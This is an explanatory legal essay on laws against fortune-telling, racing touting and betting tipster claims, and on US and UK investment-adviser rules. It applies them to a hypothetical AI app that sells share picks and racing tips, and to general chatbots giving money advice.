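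In *Rios v. Martin*, the defendants argued that the statute punishes only fraud, because to "pretend" is to deceive. Judge Jennifer Wilson consulted dictionaries from the period and found that in 1860 the word could also mean to put in a claim "truly or falsely", or to make believe. She therefore declined to dismiss the two claims against the statute as a whole, which were that it restricts speech because of its content and that it is too vague. She dismissed the claims about how the borough had treated this particular shop, with leave to amend, because the complaint showed no distinctive local policy behind that treatment.

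In the summer of 2026 the judge refused another request to dismiss the case, but she did not decide whether the statute is constitutional (Tabb, 2026, *Pennsylvania Tarot Reading Lawsuit Advances After Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss*). The Keystone's *Is tarot illegal?* quotes her example of a child who pretends to be a great white shark, and who is not trying to trick his parents "into buying a bigger or sturdier boat". A trial could take place in 2027, according to *Lawsuit Over Pennsylvania Fortune Telling Ban Moves Ahead* (2026), a report by the radio show Coast to Coast AM, which is not a legal authority. As of July 2026 a repeal bill was before the state legislature.

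Much may depend on how Pennsylvania has enforced the law. Wilson said she would consider evidence that prosecutors only ever charge fraudsters, since a settled practice can narrow a statute. The defendants offered three cases, one from 1999 and two from 2015. Rodgers's *Pa. law makes it illegal to sell tarot readings or love potions* describes two more: a woman who received probation in 2018 after allegedly cheating people out of more than $3,000, and another charged in 2023. But the visit to Hanover fits poorly with the defendants' argument, because nobody seems to have accused that shop of cheating anyone.

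Pennsylvania's statute is also broad enough to cover the example app. Its list includes pretending for gain "to give success in business, enterprise, speculation, and games of chance", which describes selling share picks and racing tips fairly well. If "pretend" includes making a true claim, showing that its tips were good would not help the provider. Prosecutors are unlikely to use this statute against a forecasting company, and a court that read it so literally would have a strong reason to strike it down. The app is safer in New York, because it claims no occult powers and few people would call a share pick a fortune. An AI tarot service that charged New Yorkers for readings would come much closer to the offence, unless it was plainly entertainment.

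### Britain and Canada drop the special offence

Britain kept the Witchcraft Act for more than two centuries. In 1944 a court used it to convict Helen Duncan, a medium, who went to prison for nine months. Spiritualists campaigned for the Act's repeal, and the Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951 replaced it. The new law required prosecutors to prove that a medium or clairvoyant had acted for reward and with intent to deceive, and it exempted performances solely for entertainment. A sincere medium therefore could not be convicted under it, much as in the later California ruling.

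Britain also repealed the 1951 Act in 2008, when it adopted general consumer regulations based on an EU directive. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since replaced those regulations. The law now treats psychics like other traders, and the main issue is whether a misleading claim is likely to affect an average customer's decision to buy. Some mediums understandably disliked this change. The authorities generally do not have to prove that a trader meant to deceive, so sincerity protects a medium less than it did under the 1951 Act.

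Canada's Criminal Code also had an offence of pretending to practise witchcraft or telling fortunes for payment, but only for people who did so "fraudulently". Parliament repealed it in December 2018, which made little practical difference because the ordinary crime of fraud already covered the same conduct.

### Lies about the sale

Prosecutors and regulators have brought large cases against American psychic businesses without relying on a ban on predictions. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued the companies behind the "Miss Cleo" telephone psychics. It alleged that they advertised free readings and then charged callers $4.99 a minute, much of it for time on hold. The FTC did not have to prove anything about tarot to obtain a settlement in which the companies paid $5 million and cancelled an estimated $500 million in customers' bills.

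Patrice Runner, a Canadian, ran a larger scheme by post for about twenty years. His company sent Americans form letters that appeared to come from well-known psychics, such as the Frenchwoman Maria Duval, who had supposedly had a vision about the recipient. The psychics had not written them. More than 1.3 million people, many of them old, sent over $175 million. A federal jury convicted him of mail and wire fraud, among other charges, in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2024.

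A court could reach that verdict without deciding whether anyone can see the future, because the lie was about who had written the letter and whether that person had given any thought to the reader. This also avoids a constitutional difficulty over belief. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a case about religious healers that Corcos cites, the Supreme Court held that people need not prove their religious doctrines in court, though a jury may still ask whether defendants believed what they said. Who wrote a letter and what a call costs are ordinary facts that don't raise this difficulty.

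Over three centuries, the offence has shifted from making predictions to making false statements to sell them. In most places, the example app's provider would have little to fear from the old bans, even if the horses it tipped kept losing. It would be at risk if it made up last season's results, or told subscribers that an analyst had studied their savings when only software had. Runner's letters only looked personal, but an AI system can write a different letter to every customer, which makes a false claim of individual attention from an expert much easier to believe.

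## How does the law treat people who sell racing and betting tips?

Since the 1940s, horse racing has had an offence of this newer kind, which depends on lying rather than predicting. In ordinary speech a tout is anyone who sells tips at a racetrack, but section 337.1 of California's Penal Code covers only those who lie to get someone to bet.

Under the statute's definition, a prosecutor must prove that the seller made a false representation, for instance that he knows the horse's trainer, and did so "knowingly and designedly", meaning that he knew it was false and made it on purpose. Recklessness usually suffices for civil fraud, but it probably doesn't make someone a tout under this wording. The prosecutor must also prove that the seller used the falsehood to get someone to bet and wanted payment for the information, so someone who lies for fun commits no offence under this section.

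Other parts of the definition help the prosecutor. It covers attempts and requests for money, so nobody needs to have placed a bet or paid. The race can take place anywhere, as long as people in California bet money on it. Because the definition includes "purported information", a seller can't argue that what he sold was too worthless to count as information. A man who falsely claims that a jockey gave him the name of the winner is a tout even if the horse wins.

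By the same logic, an honest tip that loses is lawful, even if it came from a useless system that the seller believes in. The tip itself can be a lie only if he doesn't believe it. Suppose he tips a different horse in the same race to each of eight people, tells each of them that he expects that horse to win, and afterwards asks whoever wins for a share of the winnings. At least seven of those statements were false when he made them.

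### Penalties

In California, touting is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in the county jail, or both, under *Section 337.2* (2023) of the Penal Code. A second offence means mandatory imprisonment. The fine is small for a modern business, since the example app would earn $500 from 17 subscribers in a month. But if a tout obtains more than $950, prosecutors can also charge him with grand theft under section 337.4 (2009).

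*Penal Code section 337.3* makes it a felony to falsely name an insider as the source of a tip. It covers officials of the state's Horse Racing Board or of a racetrack, and any owner, trainer or jockey licensed by the board. The maximum fine is $5,000, and a court can imprison the offender as well as or instead of imposing a fine. The heavier penalty makes sense because this lie harms more people. A bettor who hears that a jockey is passing on tips may conclude that the race is fixed, which damages the jockey and the sport.

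Section 337.5 of the California Penal Code also bars people from every racetrack in the state if they have been convicted of touting or if a track in any state has ejected them for it. This penalty, which was serious for a tout who worked the grandstand, has almost no effect on a company that sells tips through a phone.

Florida copied California's definition of touting word for word in 1947. Its statute, *Touting; defining; providing punishment; ejection from racetracks* (2013), also makes it a felony to falsely name an insider as the source of a tip, and bars touts from racetracks.

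### Why racing had its own offence

Neither statute explains why it singles out racing, but a possible reason is that California had a legal betting market to protect and earned income from it. The state's Penal Code prohibits betting on horse races, but the legislature made an exception for parimutuel betting in 1933, according to a legal opinion by the California Attorney General. In parimutuel betting, all the stakes go into a pool, and the winners share what remains after deductions. A state budget document, *8550 Horse Racing Board* (2008), lists the board's purposes as protecting the betting public, promoting racing and maximising California's revenues.

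California's touting law probably protected the racing business as well as bettors, who might not come back after losing money to a liar. The enforcement provisions fit this reading, because they had the racing board's secretary and chief investigator coordinate prosecutions. The state had no legal betting on football or baseball to protect in the same way.

In parimutuel betting, buyers also have reason to be wary of even honest tips. Winners share the pool, so each extra dollar bet on a horse reduces the payout to everyone else who backed it, and a tip becomes less valuable to each buyer as more people follow it.

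### British rules on a tipster's record

Under California's "knowingly" standard, a seller who has never checked his own record can't easily be lying about it. British advertising rules address this gap. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the UK's advertising code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints. The code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. If a tipster has no such evidence, the ASA can treat the claim as misleading without showing that it is false.

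For tipsters, the evidence is "proofing", which CAP's *Betting tipster services* defines as lodging all predictions with an independent third party before the events take place. CAP prefers a well-known firm of accountants or solicitors. The guidance covers football and other events as well as racing, and advises tipsters not to describe their predictions as very likely or certain to win.

Much of the rest deals with ways to make a poor record look good. The simplest is to quote profits only from a winning period. In 2014 the ASA ruled against Isiris Racing Services, which had advertised a profit of more than £2,800 "in just a couple of weeks". The firm had made profits in that period, but according to CAP it had chosen a winning stretch to exaggerate its success. CAP therefore requires tipsters who quote profits to state the period and the total stakes.

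Tipsters can also exaggerate their success by quoting odds that customers could not get. In 2013 a customer complained that he had phoned Isiris as soon as a tip became available and still could not bet at the advertised odds. The firm could not show that the odds had lasted long enough for customers to use them. Tipsters can also present separate winners as a "double", a single bet that pays only if both horses win, so CAP wants proof that they originally tipped the horses as a combination. The broadcast code, which the ASA publishes, prohibits claims about notional profits altogether, along with money-back guarantees and any suggestion that customers could earn a long-term income from the tips.

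A tipster can meet these standards. In 2013 the ASA accepted the records of Peter Naughton, who had emailed his tips to the *Racing Post*, a newspaper, before each race and kept screenshots of bookmakers' websites to show that the bets were available. Isiris, by contrast, received five adverse rulings between June 2012 and November 2015, perhaps partly because the ASA cannot impose fines.

Proofing prevents a seller from inventing or editing a record, but it can't show that the record came from skill, which takes hundreds of picks to establish. The EU bans traders outright from claiming that a product helps people win games of chance.

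### Tips on other sports

Most American tipsters, usually called handicappers, now sell picks on team sports, so the racing statutes do not apply to them. Their market grew after 2018, when the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from legalising sports betting. Front Office Sports describes one handicapper, a former stand-up comedian, who built a following on TikTok and charges $20 a month for his picks.

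A handicapper who lies to customers can still be charged with fraud. Cory Zeidman, a former professional poker player, helped run an organisation that advertised betting advice on national radio. Its salesmen used false names and claimed to have access to unpublished injury reports, "dirty" referees and fixed games. The information was either fictitious or came from internet searches, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Former Long Island Resident Pleads Guilty to Massive Fraud Scheme Involving Sports Betting*). Zeidman pleaded guilty in December 2024 to conspiring to commit mail and wire fraud and, Newsday reported, admitted to knowingly providing the false information.

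Zeidman's scheme would have been touting if it had involved horse racing, because he lied about his sources to get people to bet and charged for the information. Some of his picks may have been reasonable, since honest handicappers also use public research. But he faced up to 20 years in prison and about $3.6 million in forfeiture and restitution, compared with six months and $500 for a first offence of touting. Touting laws cover only horse racing, but that hardly matters for large frauds. It probably matters more for small ones, because federal prosecutors are unlikely to spend years on someone who sells dishonest picks for $20 a month.

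### AI services that sell picks

Several companies already sell something close to the example app's racing page. On Apple's App Store, BetFully, a company in San Diego, sells TrackWiz for $19.99 a month and says its algorithm "tells you exactly which horses to bet on and why". The listing also says the projections come with no guarantee of success and the app is for entertainment only. Horseplayer Toolkit's *Horse Racing Picks & Hot Tips!* costs $34.99 a month and promises an "unfair advantage" from algorithms that its developer has improved with machine learning and tested on past races. Rithmm, which charges $29.99 a month for predictions about team sports and golf, is more careful. It calls its outputs projections, not guarantees, and says its AI analyst will tell users when the data don't support a bet.

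None of those three listings gives an overall success rate, but some other sellers do. Micom Tech claims that *BetGPT*, its football app built on OpenAI's models, is "consistently achieving an 80% win rate". The listing doesn't give the odds or the period, and without the odds the figure means little. If the winning bets return $1.20 for each dollar staked, someone who wins 80% of the time loses four cents on the dollar. At even odds, the same win rate would earn 60 cents on the dollar, and the developer would have little reason to sell the system for $6.99 a month. CAP's guidance would require the developer to back the claim with proofed tips. California's touting statute would not apply even if the claim were a lie, because the app covers football.

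The seller of HorseCapper AI (2025), a racing system launched in May 2025, claims "90%+ accuracy on top selections" and a "verified track record". Betting favourites in American races win well under half the time, so picking winners 90% of the time would be astonishing, though "accuracy" may mean something looser. Even if the seller invented the number, the touting statute would fit awkwardly, because the false statement would have to be a means of getting someone to bet, and the seller is addressing people who might invest in the system or buy it.

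Other services sell tips on prediction markets. The developer of *Polymarket Prediction Alert AI* offers daily picks for Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, and ranks them by how far the AI's probability differs from the market's. This ranking is risky because Dominus found that no forecaster on ForecastBench reliably improved on the market price, so the biggest disagreements may be the AI's biggest mistakes.

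OddsJam charges $449.99 a month for picks from traders whom its algorithm has selected on Polymarket, its rival Kalshi and other platforms. But a trader's success may not come from skill. The gambling news site on360.ca reports a settlement in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, found that a man had profited on 39 of 43 Kalshi contracts about what President Trump would say. He had seen the speeches in advance. A service that chose traders by their results alone could easily have selected him, and its subscribers would have paid to copy trades based on information he was not allowed to use.

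That case concerns real inside information, whereas touting laws punish people who only pretend to have it. Other recent actions also involve betting companies and bettors more than tipsters. ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026) describes a proposed class action in Boston alleging that the betting company DraftKings used AI to target gamblers with promotions. The plaintiffs object to pressure to bet, and they could do so even if every promotion were truthful.

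### The example app's racing tips

Suppose the example app's provider invents a claim that six in ten of its racing picks won last season and advertises it. This fits California's offence well, because the provider is deliberately lying to people who will pay for the tips. People buy racing tips in order to bet, and the provider tells them to "Bet on it" on the racing page. This weakens the defence that the lie only persuaded people to subscribe and that they later decided on their own to bet. The statute does not require a separate fee for the tip, so the offence can apply even though the $30 also covers share picks and health answers.

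Inventing a source for a tip would also count as touting. If the provider falsely writes that a horse's trainer has privately predicted a win, and the trainer holds a Californian licence, the offence becomes a felony. If the trainer works only in Kentucky and has no such licence, it is still touting, as long as people in California can bet on the race. It is unclear who acted "knowingly" if the AI system makes up the trainer's remark and nobody at the company reads it.

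The provider could also lie about the system's own estimate. If the system gives a horse a 60% chance and the provider has programmed the app to display 90% because confident tips sell better, the app misstates an estimate that the provider can look up. The displayed number should therefore count as a false representation, although it looks like a prediction.

If the system actually calculates 90% but is bad at judging horses, the provider has not committed this offence, even if most of its horses lose. It would be different if the company knew from studying the results that its 90% tips won only 60% of the time, and kept advertising that nine in ten win. The touting statute would not cover a made-up record on a page of football picks, so a prosecutor would need to use general fraud law, as in Zeidman's case.

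## When does selling investment predictions create a fiduciary duty?

Someone who lies to sell share tips can face fraud charges, as a dishonest betting tipster can. American law may also require the seller of share tips to put customers' interests ahead of his own. That duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the last in a series of laws Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the House committee behind the bill wanted to protect the public from "unscrupulous tipsters and touts", and honest advisers from the stigma such people created.

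The advisers wanted that protection too. Their profession had emerged only after the First World War and had cheaper, less scrupulous rivals. A witness for the profession told senators that its members were not "hit and run" tipsters and that their work was "tailor-made", with frequent personal contact between adviser and client. Tipsters advertised in newspapers and offered a list of stocks "that are sure to go up" for a nominal price. Decades later, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this testimony when it decided whom the Act covers.

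### Who counts as an adviser

The Act defines an investment adviser as a person who is in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) or whether to buy or sell them. The advice can be direct or "through publications or writings". Anyone who issues reports on securities for compensation, as part of a regular business, is also an adviser.

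The example app's share picks fit every part of this definition because the provider charges $30 a month, runs a continuing business, and recommends shares. The app's racing tips fall outside the Act because a bet on a horse is not a security. The definition does not depend on the quality of the advice or the adviser's training.

Unless they are exempt, advisers must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, or with a state. They must keep records, and the Act restricts the contracts they can make with clients. An adviser who works without a required registration risks a court order to stop and possibly criminal penalties.

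### A newsletter that traded ahead of its readers

In 1960, Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times that year, it bought a company's shares and then recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment. Each time, the price rose within a few days and the firm sold its shares at a profit. It did not tell subscribers about this trading, which traders call scalping.

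The SEC asked for an order requiring the firm to disclose such trades. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court agreed, five to four. Both courts gave "fraud" its traditional technical meaning, and the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to injure its subscribers or that any of them had lost money.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963) reversed that decision. A seller who trades on the price moves his own tips cause has a reason to pick shares that will jump when his readers buy, instead of shares that will do well for years. The justices said that Congress had wanted to expose any conflict that might bias an adviser "consciously or unconsciously", and that readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about.

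The justices also held that Congress had recognised the adviser as a fiduciary. Courts had long required fiduciaries to disclose all material facts fully and fairly. The firm argued that its advice was honest because it believed in the shares, but the justices held that the undisclosed practice itself operated as a fraud, whatever the motive. Touting law is much more lenient towards sellers, because a racing tipster who sincerely believes in the horse he recommends has not lied.

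The SEC asked only for disclosure, not for a ban on the trades or for compensation. The justices noted that the common law had required intent and injury in damages suits between parties dealing at arm's length, so *Capital Gains* did not automatically give every disappointed subscriber a claim for damages.

### Christopher Lowe's newsletters

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company from 1974 to 1981. During that time he was convicted of misappropriating a client's money, stealing from a bank and tampering with evidence to cover up a fraud, among other offences. In May 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser.

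Lowe continued to publish the Lowe Investment and Financial Letter, which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, recommended particular shares, and advertised a telephone hotline for current information. He promised two issues a month but produced eight in fifteen months. He also sold a weekly chart service to about 40 people but never published an issue of it.

The SEC sued to stop the newsletters because Lowe was not registered. It offered no evidence that the newsletters were misleading or that Lowe had traded in the shares he recommended. The appeals court sided with the SEC, reasoning that Lowe had no more right to sell tips than a disbarred lawyer has to sell legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Lowe, though three justices thought that he was an adviser and that only his constitutional right to free speech protected him.

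Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the other five, accepted that the basic definition covered Lowe, who sold reports on securities as a regular business. But the Act's publisher's exclusion exempts anyone who publishes a "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The SEC had long read the exclusion as not protecting publications whose main purpose was to give investment advice. Stevens rejected that reading. Two years before the Act, the court had struck down a town's rule that people needed a permit to distribute literature, and Stevens inferred that Congress had not wanted to use the Act to license the press.

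On his reading, a publication must be genuine, regular and impersonal to qualify.

A "bona fide", or genuine, publication offers disinterested commentary and does not exist to promote shares for a tout. The phrase describes the publication, not its publisher, so Lowe's convictions did not count against his newsletter.

A publication's circulation is regular if its publisher does not time issues to particular market events. Lowe's schedule was unreliable, but nothing suggested that he timed issues to move a price. Circulation must also be general, meaning that the publication is on sale to the public.

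The requirement that communications stay "entirely impersonal" comes more from the purpose of the Act than from the words of the exclusion. Lowe's subscribers all read the same text, which he had not tailored to anyone's portfolio or needs.

### Why personal advice marks the line

Stevens had several reasons for drawing the line there. The SEC study behind the Act deliberately left out businesses that gave advice only through publications. Witnesses at the hearings described a personal and confidential service. The Act repeatedly refers to "clients", never to "subscribers". He also thought the dangers of fraud and overreaching that worried Congress were present in personal communications but not in publications sold on an open market.

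Stevens's argument about danger is his weakest. *Capital Gains* concerned a newsletter, and scalping works better with 5,000 readers than with one client, because one client's order rarely moves a price. Stevens conceded in a footnote that scalping is most dangerous in a publication with a large circulation, but he answered that the SEC had other remedies. These included the mail fraud statute and Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, which the SEC had recently used against a newsletter publisher.

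It is less clear how much of *Capital Gains* survived *Lowe*. Both cases involved impersonal newsletters, yet the Court treated only the *Capital Gains* publisher as a fiduciary. A possible explanation is that a publisher who secretly trades ahead of his own tips is not disinterested, so his newsletter isn't genuine and he remains an adviser. If so, a newsletter's legal status could depend on facts its readers cannot see.

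*Lowe* also left open a question that matters for software. The SEC noted that some advisers send the same untailored newsletter to several clients, and argued that this is still investment advice. Stevens declined to decide the point because Lowe's business did not work that way.

### What a registered adviser owes

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of care, an adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest, given the client's objectives, and provide monitoring over the course of the relationship. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

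Section 206 of the Act makes both duties enforceable. Part of it requires scienter, as fraud usually does, but under another part the SEC only has to show negligence, so a careless adviser can break the law without lying. The duties also bind advisers who are exempt from registration. The interpretation does not settle how far the Act applies to impersonal advice.

The same duties apply when software gives the advice. A robo-adviser asks clients questions online, builds a portfolio from the answers and manages their accounts by algorithm. The SEC's staff issued guidance for these firms in 2017, reprinted in full in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The staff treated robo-advisers as fiduciaries like any other registered adviser and suggested ways to meet the duty.

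Much of the guidance concerns disclosure, since a client who never meets a human adviser may have only the website to rely on. The staff suggested that firms explain what the algorithm does, what it assumes, when it might go wrong, and how closely people watch individual accounts. If an outside company supplies the algorithm cheaply because the algorithm steers clients into products that earn the company a fee, the firm should explain that too. Firms should avoid implying that they offer a complete financial plan if the software ignores a client's taxes or debts.

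The staff was also concerned about questionnaires. A human adviser can ask a follow-up question when a client claims to hate risk and then asks for the riskiest portfolio, but an online form may accept both answers. The staff suggested that the software flag such contradictions. Flagging them would not help with people whose answers change over time, such as the 41% of households in the survey described earlier who gave a different answer about risk two years later. The staff's only suggestion for that problem was to tell clients how and when to update their information.

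Finally, a registered adviser needs written compliance policies. The staff suggested that these cover testing the code before and after launch, including backtesting (running it on past data). One aim is to check that the code "performs as represented". So if a firm advertises that its forecasts are right 70% of the time, its compliance staff should be able to check this.

### Trading software and invented track records

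Regulators have brought cases against sellers of automated forecasts since the 1990s, mostly over their advertising. The best-known cases involve futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures under a separate law, the Commodity Exchange Act.

From 1993 to 1996, R&W Technical Services sold more than 1,000 copies of a trading program for about $2,500 each. The program analysed each day's market data and recommended trades for the next morning. The company advertised enormous profits from seven years of trading with the system, and called these results "certified". But it had only run the program on live prices and recorded what it would have gained or lost, without ever trading real money.

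R&W argued that simulating its trades made little difference, because it had used live data and so had not benefited from hindsight. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in *R & W Technical Services Ltd. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000). Simulated trades cost almost nothing, so a seller can test many systems and advertise only the one that did best. If a seller tests 20 worthless systems and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The judges noted that nobody had accused R&W of doing this, but they held that a reasonable buyer would still want to know that the results were hypothetical.

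R&W also argued that because it sold software, not futures, any lie was unconnected with futures trading. The judges replied that people may read a financial magazine for pleasure, but nobody spends thousands of dollars on a trading program without seriously intending to trade.

The appeals court upheld the finding of fraud but threw out the $2.375 million penalty. The CFTC had shown no customer losses and had refused to hear evidence that customers were satisfied. Apparently only 11 buyers had used the money-back guarantee, and the CFTC's own witness had made $60,000 in a year with the program. R&W was liable for misdescribing how it had tested the system, even though the system may have worked fairly well.

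AVCO sold a similar program, Recurrence, for up to $4,500. It advertised that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, a return of 833% a year, but those trades were also hypothetical. Customers who followed the program lost substantial sums, and AVCO kept making the claims after they complained. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld the finding of fraud and an order to give up $701,534 in profits. In another case, the CFTC found that the sellers of several trading systems had advertised hypothetical profits without mentioning that their real trading over the same period had gone far worse.

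Both appeals courts also considered whether software sellers were "commodity trading advisors", the futures equivalent of investment advisers. The publisher's exclusion in futures law is narrower than the one for investment advisers, because it protects only publishers whose trading advice is incidental to their main business. It did not cover R&W and AVCO because advice was their main business. The Fifth Circuit added that the programs were not regular publications either, because they produced a recommendation only when the market met certain conditions. It took the regular-publication test from *Lowe*, and the Second Circuit adopted the same reasoning.

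The trial judge thought Recurrence gave personalised advice, but the Second Circuit doubted it. AVCO had not tailored the advice to its customers' "needs, resources and sophistication", and every copy of the program responded to the same market in the same way. A program's advice can therefore be impersonal even if it reacts instantly to prices.

### Claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC announced its first settlements with investment advisers over false claims about AI. Delphia had said its AI used clients' data to help predict which companies were "about to make it big", but the firm had not built that capability. Global Predictions had advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts" and called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

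Both firms were registered advisers, so the SEC could rely on its rule against untrue statements in advisers' advertising. It did not have to prove that the forecasts were bad or that any client had lost money. The phrase the SEC challenged in Global Predictions' advertising is very close to the example app's "expert-level".

In June 2026 a federal court in Colorado imposed the largest of these penalties, ordering AI Financial Education Foundation to pay $1,182,254, almost three times what Delphia and Global Predictions paid together. According to the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026), the company had told the regulator in a 2024 filing that it managed $10 million, advised a private fund and had an office near Denver. The SEC alleged that the business occupying that office had never heard of the company. AI Financial Education Foundation didn't contest the case, so the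 court entered judgment by default. The case had little to do with AI, and no forecast was in dispute. It shows only that a business can use "AI" in its name to look established.

In July 2023 the SEC also proposed a broader rule on conflicts of interest in the predictive technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. For example, an app might learn that certain notifications make a user trade more often, which earns the firm more money whether or not the user benefits. A firm would have had to eliminate any such conflict that put its interests ahead of the investor's, or neutralise the conflict's effect. Disclosing the conflict, the remedy in *Capital Gains*, would not have been enough.

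The SEC's main argument was that these systems can be too complex, and adapt to users too quickly, for disclosure to work. Firms objected that the definition of covered technology could include an ordinary spreadsheet. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with more than a dozen others. Advisers who use AI therefore still have the older duty to eliminate or disclose conflicts. Even if adopted, the rule would have applied only to brokers and advisers that the SEC already regulated, so it would not have covered a company outside the Act.

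### The example app's share picks

The provider of the example app is probably an investment adviser. The app asks users about their savings and fits its share picks to the answers. Under *Lowe*, the Act still covers this kind of individual advice, which the Second Circuit found missing in Recurrence. The provider's best argument is that *Lowe* refers to "person-to-person" relationships, and no person at the company reads a subscriber's details. But the SEC's staff treats robo-advisers as fiduciaries even when clients have little or no human contact. Unlike the app, robo-advisers also control their clients' accounts, but Stevens listed control over money as only one sign of an advisory relationship. Another was "individualized, investment-related interactions", which the app has every time a user asks for a pick.

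If so, it would have to register unless an exemption applied, and it would owe each subscriber duties of care and loyalty. It could not secretly buy shares before the app recommended them. It would also need a reasonable basis for thinking that a pick suited the user, which would be hard to establish for some subscribers. For someone with $5,000 in savings, the $360 annual fee is 7.2% of the total, so the picks would have to beat a cheap diversified fund by roughly that much every year to cover the fee.

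Now suppose the provider drops the questions and sends the same ten picks each Monday to anyone who subscribes. If the provider has no stake in the shares, this looks like Lowe's newsletter, and the provider is probably not an adviser. The "expert-level" slogan would not change that by itself, though false claims about past results could be securities fraud.

Small design choices could remove this protection. If the app sends an alert whenever its model detects a price movement, the picks are no longer regular in the sense *Lowe* requires. A chat window where subscribers can ask whether to sell their own shares resembles the hotline in *Lowe*. The trial judge had barred Lowe from giving subscribers information by telephone, and Lowe did not challenge that ban as it applied to personalised advice. The weekly list might lose its protection as well, because Stevens wrote that the exclusion does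 not cover publications that advisers distribute as part of a personal service.

The hardest case is an app that asks about a user's savings, ignores the answers and gives everyone the same picks "chosen for you". *Lowe* did not address whether such advice is personal. An SEC rule written for another purpose, but quoted in the SEC's 2019 interpretation, defines impersonal advice as advice that does not "purport to meet the objectives or needs of specific individuals". The app's picks would be personal under that definition, because the provider claims to have fitted them to the user. That seems the better answer, since subscribers who believe the picks suit their circumstances will rely on them as they would on an adviser's. The provider would then owe them a fiduciary duty, and would already have breached it by lying about how it chose the picks.

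## Is a general chatbot that gives money advice a regulated adviser?

The rule in *Lowe* separates a publication that anyone can buy from advice fitted to one person, and a general-purpose chatbot has features of both. Anyone can open ChatGPT, as anyone can buy a newspaper, but ChatGPT can also ask about a user's age, debts and savings and write an answer for that user alone. When the Supreme Court decided *Lowe* in 1985, a business would have needed a huge number of advisers to do this for millions of people.

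The provider's purpose also complicates the classification. Lowe's subscribers paid for investment commentary, whereas the provider of a general chatbot sets out to answer questions in general, and a user may ask about shares as well as recipes or job applications.

### The American definition

In 1987 guidance, SEC staff interpreted the Investment Advisers Act's definition of an adviser broadly. Any economic benefit counts as compensation, including a single fee for several services, and it need not come from the person advised. Someone who gives advice about specific securities more than occasionally is in the business of advising. Under this interpretation, a company whose chatbot regularly tells subscribers whether to buy particular shares comes close to meeting the definition. The publisher's exclusion probably wouldn't apply, because the chatbot tailors its answers to each user.

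The provider's better argument is that it supplies a general tool, like the maker of a spreadsheet, and isn't in the advice business. The sellers of trading software in the previous section could not make this argument because they sold only trading programs.

In February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division responsible for investment advisers, asked in a speech whether an AI model would need to register as an adviser. The Investment Advisers Act, read literally, probably doesn't require that, since it defines a person as a human being or a company. But the model's provider is a company, so the practical question is whether the provider must register because of what its model tells people. Daly's speech is not a rule and doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners.

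Registration would change the product considerably. Under the duty of care, a chatbot could not properly answer "Should I buy Tesla?" without first asking about the user's savings and plans. The duty of loyalty would apply to any commercial deal between the provider and a broker its chatbot recommended.

Since OpenAI added a personal finance service to ChatGPT in 2026, it can't easily say that financial questions reach it by accident. The Advisers Act covers advice about securities, so much of personal finance, including budgets, credit cards and mortgages, falls outside it. But if the service told a user to sell half her shares in one company because she owned too many, that would be advice about securities based on her own holdings. A notice that the service is no substitute for a professional adviser would not settle its legal status, because the Act defines an adviser by what the business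 does.

### What counts as regulated advice in Britain

According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), regulated advice in the UK is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and a firm needs FCA authorisation to give it. Guidance is information, or help in narrowing the options, that stops short of a personal recommendation. "A tracker fund spreads your money over many companies" is guidance. "You retire in two years, so sell your shares in this airline" is advice. Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", which is suggestions designed for a group of customers with something in common, such as large cash savings.

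The Regulated Activities Order 2001 is stricter for companies without authorisation, which can carry on a regulated activity by advising on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice isn't personal. Only authorised firms benefit from the narrower test. The order exempts newspapers and other periodicals, but only if their principal purpose is not to give investment advice. Stevens rejected a similar test in *Lowe*.

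In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA said that people who ask general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT or Claude about their finances "aren't receiving regulated advice". It reasoned that these tools respond to all sorts of prompts and are not set up to help with financial advice, research or decisions. But it said a system deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter" of FCA regulation.

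This distinction matters most when advice goes wrong. Suppose the same underlying model gives two people the same bad advice, to put £20,000 into one company. One used an authorised adviser's app, so she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes at no charge to the customer, and may be able to claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the adviser has gone bust. The other used a general-purpose chatbot, so he can do neither. Consumer protection law might help him, but Mills notes that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, thinks how well that law works depends on the context.

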